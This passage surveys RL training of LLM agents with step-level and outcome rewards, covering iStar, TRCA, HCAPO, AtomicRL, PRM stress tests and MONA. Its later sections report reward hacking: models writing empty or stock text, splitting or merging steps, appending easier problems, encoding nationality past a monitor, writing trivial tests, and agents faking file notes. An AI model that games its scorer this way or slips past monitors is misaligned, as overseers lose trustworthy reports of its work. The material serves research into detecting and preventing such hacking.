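| PPO | 78.2% ± 4.5 | |
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

The most informative comparison is between RLOO with and without iStar, whose step rewards added 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on the puzzle. iStar's lead over GiGPO is convincing on the puzzle but small on WebShop, given how much the runs varied. Liu and colleagues report each method's best validation score, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

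iStar was also tested on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals through conversation and GPT-4o rates how well they achieve them from 0 to 10. With iStar, the score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are reported as improvements of up to 14% and 48%, but in relative terms they are about 2% and 7%.

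An ablation on WebShop varied where training applied the step scores. Plain RLOO reached 76.6%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and scoring every token gave 82.0%. Scoring whole steps and keeping their advantages separate from the outcome gave 89.1%. These differences suggest that the benefit depends on where training applies the score as well as on the scorer, though each figure comes from a single run and 89.1% is 2.6 points above iStar's three-run average.

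The scorer is trained only on which rollouts did better, so in the refund task nothing in its training would lead it to reward the request for a photograph.

Once all the rollouts in a group succeed, the step scores determine the update after normalization, as a small length penalty would. The agent then trains on noise if the remaining differences in those scores don't reflect real differences in the quality of the steps.

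### Checks written before training

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds information that the outcome doesn't contain. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each type of task. Five concern evidence, such as whether the action revealed the location of an object the task requires. Five concern execution, such as whether the agent picked up the right object, and five identify invalid actions, such as a malformed command. A program fills in the details of each task and applies the checks to what the environment showed before and after each action, so no language model judges the steps during training.

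The step reward combines two sums. The first counts every check that the step satisfies, counting invalid ones as negative. The second, weighted four times as heavily, counts an evidence or execution check only the first time the agent satisfies it. Without the second sum, an agent could collect most of its step reward by repeating one useful action. Like the shop's one-time bonus for requesting a photograph, the first-time rewards are not deducted at the end, so they can change which policy scores best.

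Zhang and colleagues designed the method for agents that rarely succeed. They sampled rollouts from an untrained 1.5B model on several long tasks. Of these rollouts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Human annotators and a language-model judge still found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts. That figure includes actions that merely executed properly, so it isn't the share of actions where the agent made the right decision.

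The agent improved faster early in training with the checks. On ALFWorld household tasks that require two objects, it reached 69.2% success after 3,840 rollouts, while GRPO had reached 46.7% after 6,400. Using the first-time rewards without the repeated ones lowered the overall ALFWorld success rate from 92.0% to 88.3%.

If a shop included "requested a photograph after a claim of damage" among the execution checks, TRCA would separate rollouts A and B at the step where they differ.

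### Redistributing the outcome reward

HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, adds neither a step scorer nor a list of checks. It asks how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{state, successful outcome})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{state})}$$

In the refund task, the agent chooses the right order in half of all rollouts and in every successful one, so the ratio for that choice is 2. It asks for a photograph in half of all rollouts and in half of the successful ones, so the ratio for that request is 1. Multiplying the outcome reward by the ratio gives the choice of order, which affected success, twice as much credit as the request for a photograph.

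These probabilities can't be calculated directly for free text, so HCAPO shows the agent's own model the successful end state and measures the probability the model then assigns to the words of each action. It divides this by the average for all the actions in the same rollout, which it uses in place of the probability without hindsight.

That substitute can be inaccurate. Suppose the model gives a routine click a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is shown the outcome, and the average for the rollout is 0.6. The true ratio is 1, but HCAPO computes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and treats the click as important. The method also can't identify the good steps in a failed rollout when failure earns zero, because zero times any ratio is zero.

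Tan and colleagues report that using HCAPO instead of GRPO raised a 7B model's success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps brought the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%.

The TRCA experiments compare HCAPO with other credit-assignment methods, including GraphGPO. GraphGPO combines a task's rollouts into a map of states and credits each action by how it relates to successful end states. Like GiGPO and HCAPO, it needs only the outcome reward.

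| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 94.5% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

TRCA scored highest in every column. But GraphGPO, which doesn't check steps, achieved about 90% or more of TRCA's gain over GRPO on ALFWorld and about 60% on WebShop. The remaining difference on ALFWorld is within the variation between training runs.

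The 7B scores for HCAPO in this table are the same as those Tan and colleagues published, but GRPO's WebShop score is 75.0% instead of their 66.1%. HCAPO therefore trails GRPO by 1.2 points here, whereas it led by 7.7 points in their comparison. In the iStar experiments, GRPO reached 80.1% on WebShop with a model of the same family and size. GRPO's three scores span 14 points, which is more than any gain over GRPO on WebShop reported in any of the three papers. Differences in prompts, test tasks and training settings can all contribute to this spread. Gains measured within one experiment are therefore much more reliable than rankings compiled from several papers.

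### Blame that crosses a boundary

The cleanest comparison between changing the reward and changing how credit is assigned comes from robotics. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot arm movements. Each task consists of several subtasks, such as picking up one object and then another. If the robot completes the first subtask but fails at the second, ordinary PPO assigns some of the blame to the movements that succeeded.

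PPO calculates how much better or worse each step went than its critic predicted. A step's advantage is the sum of these errors from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones. SAPO, the AtomicRL version, also reduces errors that pass back from a failed subtask into the one before by multiplying them by a factor κ, but it doesn't do this for errors that pass back from a successful subtask. With κ = 1, SAPO is the same as PPO.

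A separate model detects where one subtask ends and the next begins, and estimates progress. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 150 rollouts, using annotations that a vision-language model produced and people corrected. With this model, they compared three rewards under both algorithms: a reward only for success at the end, a reward for each completed subtask, and a denser reward for every change in estimated progress. The figures below are success rates on ten simulated tasks.

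| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Every change in progress | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Every change in progress, faded out | | 89.6% |

Under PPO, the densest reward did best. Under SAPO, the subtask reward was ahead by 0.4 points, or two trials if the ablation used the benchmark's standard 500. That difference is too small to show that sparser rewards are better. Switching from PPO to SAPO had a much larger effect, between 7 and 10 points for every reward. SAPO with only a final-outcome reward beat PPO with the densest reward by six points.

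Zhang and colleagues fade out the progress reward because they found that it helps most while the robot still fails often. They argue that it can later draw the robot towards local gains and dilute the signal from final success. The result is consistent with that reasoning, but fading scored only 0.6 points higher than keeping the progress reward at full strength.

SAPO succeeds with an outcome reward, but it still requires process supervision. The annotated rollouts mark where the subtasks begin and which of them failed, and the algorithm uses this information to assign credit instead of adding it to the reward.

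Shielding earlier steps from blame can also hide the real cause of a failure. If the robot puts a mug down where it blocks the drawer it has to open next, the first subtask still counts as complete, and the bad placement gets only part of the blame when the second subtask fails. Such cases seem to have been rare in these tasks, since blocking all blame at the boundary between subtasks (κ = 0) still gave 87.2%, close to the best result of 87.8% at κ = 0.3.

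SAPO also cannot create a preference that is absent from the outcome. Suppose a critic predicts a 50% chance of success before the service agent picks an order, so its error is +0.5 if the agent picks the right order and −0.5 if it picks the wrong one. Suppose also that verification and refund are separate subtasks, κ = 0.3, and later errors otherwise count in full. The verification step then receives +0.5 in A and −0.15 in C, and the skipped check receives +0.5 in B and −0.15 in D. Verifying and skipping both average +0.175.

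### Choosing where to spend rollouts

Developers can also keep the reward fixed and change which rollouts the agent collects. Wu and colleagues tried two such methods on TravelPlanner. DAPO discards groups in which all rollouts earn the same reward. ARPO starts extra branches from points where the model's next token is uncertain.

| Model and reward | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MACRO | 30.1% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
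| 3B, MACRO | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| 7B, SUM | 62.8% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Both methods helped the smallest model more than any change to the reward did. With the largest model, both did worse than plain GRPO, and ARPO used 547 GPU hours compared with GRPO's 368. Each figure again comes from a single run.

AtomicRL tracks how often the robot completes each subtask. It gives more practice to tasks that contain a weak subtask and encourages more varied movements during that subtask. This raised the success rate from 89.6% to 91.2%.

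A mistaken estimate does less harm here than it would in a reward. If the system underestimates the robot's skill at opening drawers, it wastes some rollouts on drawers, but a failed attempt still earns no task reward.

### Are outcome rewards enough?

The argument for step signals is strongest when the agent almost never succeeds. If every rollout in a group scores zero, as happened in 85.6% of the groups in the TRCA sample, GRPO, GiGPO and HCAPO have no advantage to distribute across steps. A check that recognizes a valid search or the right object can still distinguish between failed rollouts. Ren and Xie's combination lock shows that the problem can be exponentially hard without such signals. TRCA's fast start and the early benefit of AtomicRL's progress reward fit this argument.

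Those who favour outcome rewards can reply that developers have other ways to produce a few successes, such as training first on a stronger model's rollouts or mixing in easier tasks. The 7B travel agent succeeded 19.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the 1.5B model 6.9%. If every request were equally hard, 83% of the 7B model's groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one success, compared with 44% for the 1.5B model. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real shares were probably lower, but both models evidently succeeded often enough to learn from SUCCESS.

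Once an agent sometimes succeeds, better credit assignment provides much of the benefit of step rewards. GraphGPO comes close to TRCA on household tasks, and SAPO gains more from changing which steps are blamed than PPO gains from denser rewards. If the only reward is for an outcome that a program checks, the agent also has no step scorer to exploit.

On this evidence, a developer whose agent already succeeds occasionally should try improving credit assignment before building a step scorer. For an agent that nearly always fails, simple checks on steps look worthwhile. This advice may not apply to the largest systems or to longer tasks. The language models in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues say they don't know how their results would apply to much larger models. The demonstrations for TravelPlanner averaged about nine tool calls, far fewer than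 the 100 turns at which credit assignment should be hardest.

Nearly all of these experiments measure final success, and the dispute is about how to reach it. Liu and colleagues do report that iStar's rollouts became shorter as success rose, which they interpret as fewer unnecessary actions. In a shop, shorter rollouts could also mean that the agent had stopped asking for photographs. If a TRCA check had taught the agent to ask for photographs more often, the success rate would not show that either.

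## What happens when a model is trained against a step scorer

In controlled training runs, the step scores that helped agents usually supplemented an outcome reward. Other experiments use the step score as the main or only reward, which shows whether a policy that raises the score also gets better at the task.

### High scores and wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The only reward was a score from a process reward model (PRM). The researchers also tracked how many answers were right, but didn't use this in training. They tried two public PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen's PRM is meant to detect the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step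 score.

| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% | elaborate but wrong reasoning |
| Qwen, 7B | reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | fell to 0% | one stock sentence |

The paper's summary gives rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, although only the Qwen run clearly reached the first figure.

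When trained against the Qwen PRM, the policy stopped doing mathematics and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no errors for the PRM to penalize. The PRM's scores also depend little on the question. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, removing the question from the input lowered them by only 0.07 on average.

For the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from style. They had GPT-4o reword the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average PRM score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may come from wrong steps that the PRM scores as correct. It doesn't reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

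A routine robustness test might not have revealed this weakness. Rewording solutions that no model had optimized against the PRM lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. When the researchers searched directly for token strings that raise a PRM's score on wrong solutions, the smallest PRM was very vulnerable, while the two larger ones mostly resisted.

The experiment resembles a stress test more than ordinary training. The policy was small and could hardly earn reward by solving such hard problems. An accuracy of 3–4% on the 2024 AIME is about one right answer out of 30. All the problems were mathematical, and the reward had no outcome term. A sound PRM would still have given the policy low scores, so the runs are good evidence against using either PRM as the only reward. They don't show what would happen to a policy that can already solve many of its problems.

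### A good selector that fails in training

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested such policies. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, and first used it to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen answer was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. They then used the PRM to train three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems.

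Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. When a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters was trained with this sum, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

The model had learned to plan without solving the problem. For example, a response might have three planning steps that the process reward model (PRM) scores highly, and three solution steps that contain mistakes.

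| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Solve 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Solve 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Solve 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The sum makes every planning step more likely and every solution step less likely. Cheng and colleagues replace it with the minimum, as in the last column. If w is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step t is

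$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

A response is then judged by its worst step, and the steps that led to that one are penalized too. In practice, the researchers weight the lowest score near 1 and the rest near 0, then add up the weighted scores as usual.

Using the minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps. But in the example, a response that stops after the plan has a minimum of 0.9, while the full response has a minimum of −0.3. Flawed solutions no longer reinforce the plans that precede them, so the model may take longer to learn to leave out the solution. However, training still rewards a response without a solution once the model samples one.

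Every run that used only the PRM ended in reward hacking, in one case at step 270. The model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether a solution follows.

Before that point, the models had made real progress. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks for the best version saved during training.

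| Model | Before training | PRM only | Known answers only | PRM, plus known answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with the process reward model (PRM) alone did about as well as training on known answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. (The reported average of 49.3% seems to be a mistake, because the five scores behind it average 48.3%.) A developer who relied on the PRM alone would still need some problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, because the PRM's score keeps rising after the model has stopped solving problems.

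Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the highest average score for all three models. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the mixed reward and 60.0% with either reward alone. The lead on the other four benchmarks averages 0.6 points.

Adding rewards for matching known answers didn't prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in a run that mixed the two, training failed at step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer, and its accuracy dropped sharply within five training steps. Using a detector to withhold the answer reward from such responses helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

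### Splitting steps and merging them

A developer can also average the step scores, so that longer solutions don't automatically earn more. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this with a PRM that labels each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It learned from majority votes among a language model's repeated checks, without human labels or known answers. For a solution with n steps, of which the PRM accepts k, one of their rewards was

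$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where y is 1 if the final verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a five-step solution has one wrong step and gets an unfavourable verdict. Its reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits each of the four correct steps into four trivial ones, the PRM accepts 16 of 17 steps and the reward rises to 0.4 × 16/17 ≈ 0.38, although the mistake is still there. The difference is small, but it determines the GRPO advantages whenever all solutions in a group get the same verdict.

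During training, the model began splitting its steps into smaller ones. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, spreading simple additions over several steps. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

Another of their rewards gives +1/K for a correct step and −1/K for a wrong one, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A solution with only correct steps therefore always totals 1. But the method then normalizes the step rewards across all solutions in the group and adds up the normalized rewards from each step onwards. If a group contains two correct solutions, one with five steps and one with a single step, the six step rewards have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

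| | Five-step solution | One-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each step | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total reward | 1 | 1 |
| Normalized reward for each step | −0.45 | +2.24 |
| Step advantage at the first step | −2.24 | +2.24 |

The formula subtracts the mean five times from one solution and only once from the other. The step advantage has a weight of just 0.2 in the full method, but it is the only term that differs between two solutions with the same verdict. In training, the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The PRM usually accepted the first part of that step, so the solution earned full credit. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average for each step, their model also ended up writing one enormous step.

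The model exploited the PRM even when the PRM graded the whole solution at once. It learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that problem instead of the assigned one. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

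With that rule in place, the verdict worked well as a reward. A model trained on it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. This counts against DeepSeek's view that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking. However, the reward was a single number per solution, so every step got the same credit. The PRM wrote out its reasons before each label, which seems to have mattered more than the labels themselves. On three of the benchmarks, the policy averaged 41.1% when trained with a PRM that gave reasons, 34.0% with one that gave only labels, and 33.5% with a model that judged only the final answer.

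A fourth method uses the step labels without turning them into rewards. It starts from the usual advantage for the whole solution, then sets it to zero at correct steps in below-average solutions and at wrong steps in above-average ones. In the refund task, with labels from a scorer that had access to the shop's policy, the method would leave +1 for verification in A and −1 for the skipped check in D, and set the advantage to zero for the decisions in B and C. The average advantage would then be +0.5 for verifying and −0.5 for skipping.

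This method reached 44.0% on the same three benchmarks, the best result of the four. Two of the benchmarks are AIME sets with only 30 problems each, so its lead of about three points over the plain verdict is uncertain. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the model's solutions kept getting longer. The PRM found few of the errors in long solutions, so the method had little to set to zero.

### Repeating the same criticism

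*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a model being trained as a judge. The judge reads two responses, criticizes them and picks the better one. It gets an outcome reward for picking the response that people preferred, and a process reward based on how closely its criticisms match those that people wrote.

In an early version, the process reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the judge had covered, so the judge wrote as many criticisms as it could. Wang and colleagues then switched to a measure that also penalized unnecessary criticisms. Late in training, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the language model that compares the criticisms to check for repetition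 first.

### How far the remedies work

The table compares three remedies with the failures described so far. Some entries come from experiments and others follow from the formulas.

| Failure | Minimum instead of sum | Penalty for extra steps | Step reward only if the outcome is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate wrong reasoning | helps if the PRM gives at least one wrong step a low score | doesn't target the errors | removes the reward, unless the answer is easy to guess |
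| Near-empty text | failed in two experiments | makes it more attractive | removes the reward |
| Splitting steps | removes the gain | works if the penalty is large enough | still pays in successful attempts |
| Merging steps | can make it more attractive | makes it more attractive | still pays in successful attempts |
| Repetition | removes the gain from repeating a good step | works only if each repetition counts as a step | probably failed in the judge's training |

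Scoring a solution by its lowest step score stops a model from earning more by adding good steps, but near-empty text can still score well. This happened with Cheng and colleagues' own PRM and with the Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack*, which already used the minimum. Using the minimum can also encourage the model to merge steps. If a PRM wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, a correct solution has a 60% chance of no flags when it has ten steps and a 95% chance when it has one.

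A penalty for extra steps has to exceed the reward gained by splitting steps. In the example above, 12 extra steps raised the reward by 0.056, so a deduction of 0.005 per step would just outweigh the gain. The deduction would also discourage necessary steps, such as requesting a photograph. To prevent merging, developers would also have to penalize using too few steps. They therefore have to decide what range of lengths is reasonable, which is difficult when some tasks need three steps and others thirty.

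Paying step rewards only when the outcome is right, sometimes called outcome gating, gives no credit to a policy that writes nothing useful. Wang and colleagues define their judge's reward in this way:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\lambda\,R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the judge picks the preferred response}\\ 0 & \text{if it picks the other}\end{cases}$$

If the run with repeated criticisms also used this formula, as seems likely, gating didn't prevent the repetition, because the judge could still receive the process reward on every comparison it got right.

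The evidence for gating is also weaker than the reported averages suggest. Those averages are 64.8% accuracy with gating and 62.8% without it, but the gated version's seven benchmark scores average only 63.4%, which reduces the gain to about 0.6 points. Gating may do little for a judge because the judge chooses between only two answers and can often guess the right one. In a separate check on existing models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticisms in 26% of the cases where its choice was correct.

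In the refund task, gating the verification bonus would keep an agent from earning it when it refunds the wrong order. Suppose the first request for a photograph earns 0.2, but only if the agent refunds the right order. Rollout A then gets 1.2, B gets 1.0, and C and D get 0. GRPO gives the rollouts that verify an average advantage of +0.09 and those that skip verification −0.09. Without the gate, the averages would be +0.20 and −0.20, so gating also cuts the signal for verification roughly in half.

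Gating step rewards on success protects against hacking, but it gives the fewest rewards to agents that rarely succeed, which could benefit from them most. Most of the groups sampled for TRCA contained no success, so a gated step reward would have been zero throughout those groups.

### Approval without credit from later results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses plans in which an early step sets up a later exploit. It defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return only if the agent combines at least two of its steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it passes credit for a later reward back to the step that made it possible.

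MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each step only with its own reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero. So that the agent can still learn to plan, an overseer adds an estimate of how much the step will help later on. In state s, the method chooses the action a that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer may be a person, a reward model or a language model, and may take a long time to decide, but must not see what the action led to.

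Suppose the service agent begins by writing a case note that names the order in question, and a program later checks the refund against that note. An honest note earns approval of 1.0, and the agent then passes the check 60% of the time. A note that names whichever order is easiest to find earns 0.8, because the overseer is slightly suspicious, but the agent then always passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the convenient note because its expected total reward is higher, at 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 against 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. MONA trains the note-writing step on approval alone, so it reinforces the honest note, which earns 1.0 against 0.8.

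Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings that they designed to make such plans possible.

| Setting | What ordinary training led to | What the researchers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code that must pass them | tests so simple that almost any code passes | varied tests that represent the problem |
| Summarizing a loan application, then deciding on it, while a monitor looks for mentions of nationality | summaries that secretly encode nationality | a summary and a decision that leave nationality out |
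| Pushing blocks in a small grid while a camera records the score | blocking the camera and then scoring twice | scoring with one block |

In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the exploit and MONA did not, although both had access to the same information. In the programming task, the researchers trained ten models with each method. The models from ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA's but wrote worse programs, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. For example, they wrote tests that all had the same correct output, which made the code trivial to write.

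These are small demonstrations. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the longer task was a toy grid. They show that the method can block a known exploit, but not how well it would work on a task with a hundred tool calls.

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the score of a single step, so the agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer. If the overseer mistakenly gave the convenient note a score of 1.1, the agent would learn to write it. MONA also wouldn't stop the agent from giving a near-empty reply or writing in a style that the scorer overrates.

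MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Performance wouldn't suffer if the approval always equalled the advantage under the optimal policy, but in practice any error in the approval carries over to the agent's policy. Farquhar and colleagues found that approval with better foresight improved the policy, but that even noisy approval could work well. In January 2025 they advised against training current systems with MONA, because they considered the risks from those systems limited, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

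The rule against observed consequences excludes many of the step scorers used for agents. A PRM trained on the success rates of continuations gives a high score to any step that tends to precede success, including a step that sets up an exploit. The convenient note would get the highest score from such a PRM, because the agent always passes afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that multi-step hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes, even if each step receives only its own reward.

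In the shop example, an overseer who knew the policy could directly approve the agent's request for a photograph, so training with MONA would teach the agent to ask for one even though the refund doesn't depend on asking.

### From mathematics to agents

Most of this evidence about learned step scorers comes from mathematics. Tiwari, Cheng, Rahman and their colleagues trained only on math problems, and the model that repeated its criticisms was a judge. The failed run of Choudhury's household agent is an exception, but it used a text game with short rollouts.

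Agents may show the same failures in different forms. A service agent can't merge all its steps into one, because it needs the customer's reply or a tool's result before it can choose the next action. But it can easily split them, for instance by looking up five orders in five calls when one would do. An average of step scores would reward the extra calls, much as the bicycle's reward favored riding in circles.

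Agents can also change what a scorer reads. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exploiting a scorer's weaknesses and altering the environment through which it observes the work, for example by rewriting tests or tampering with logs. A model that only writes a mathematical solution cannot alter that environment, but a service agent could falsely note in the customer's file that a photograph had arrived. A step scorer that relied on the file would then accept the refund as verified.
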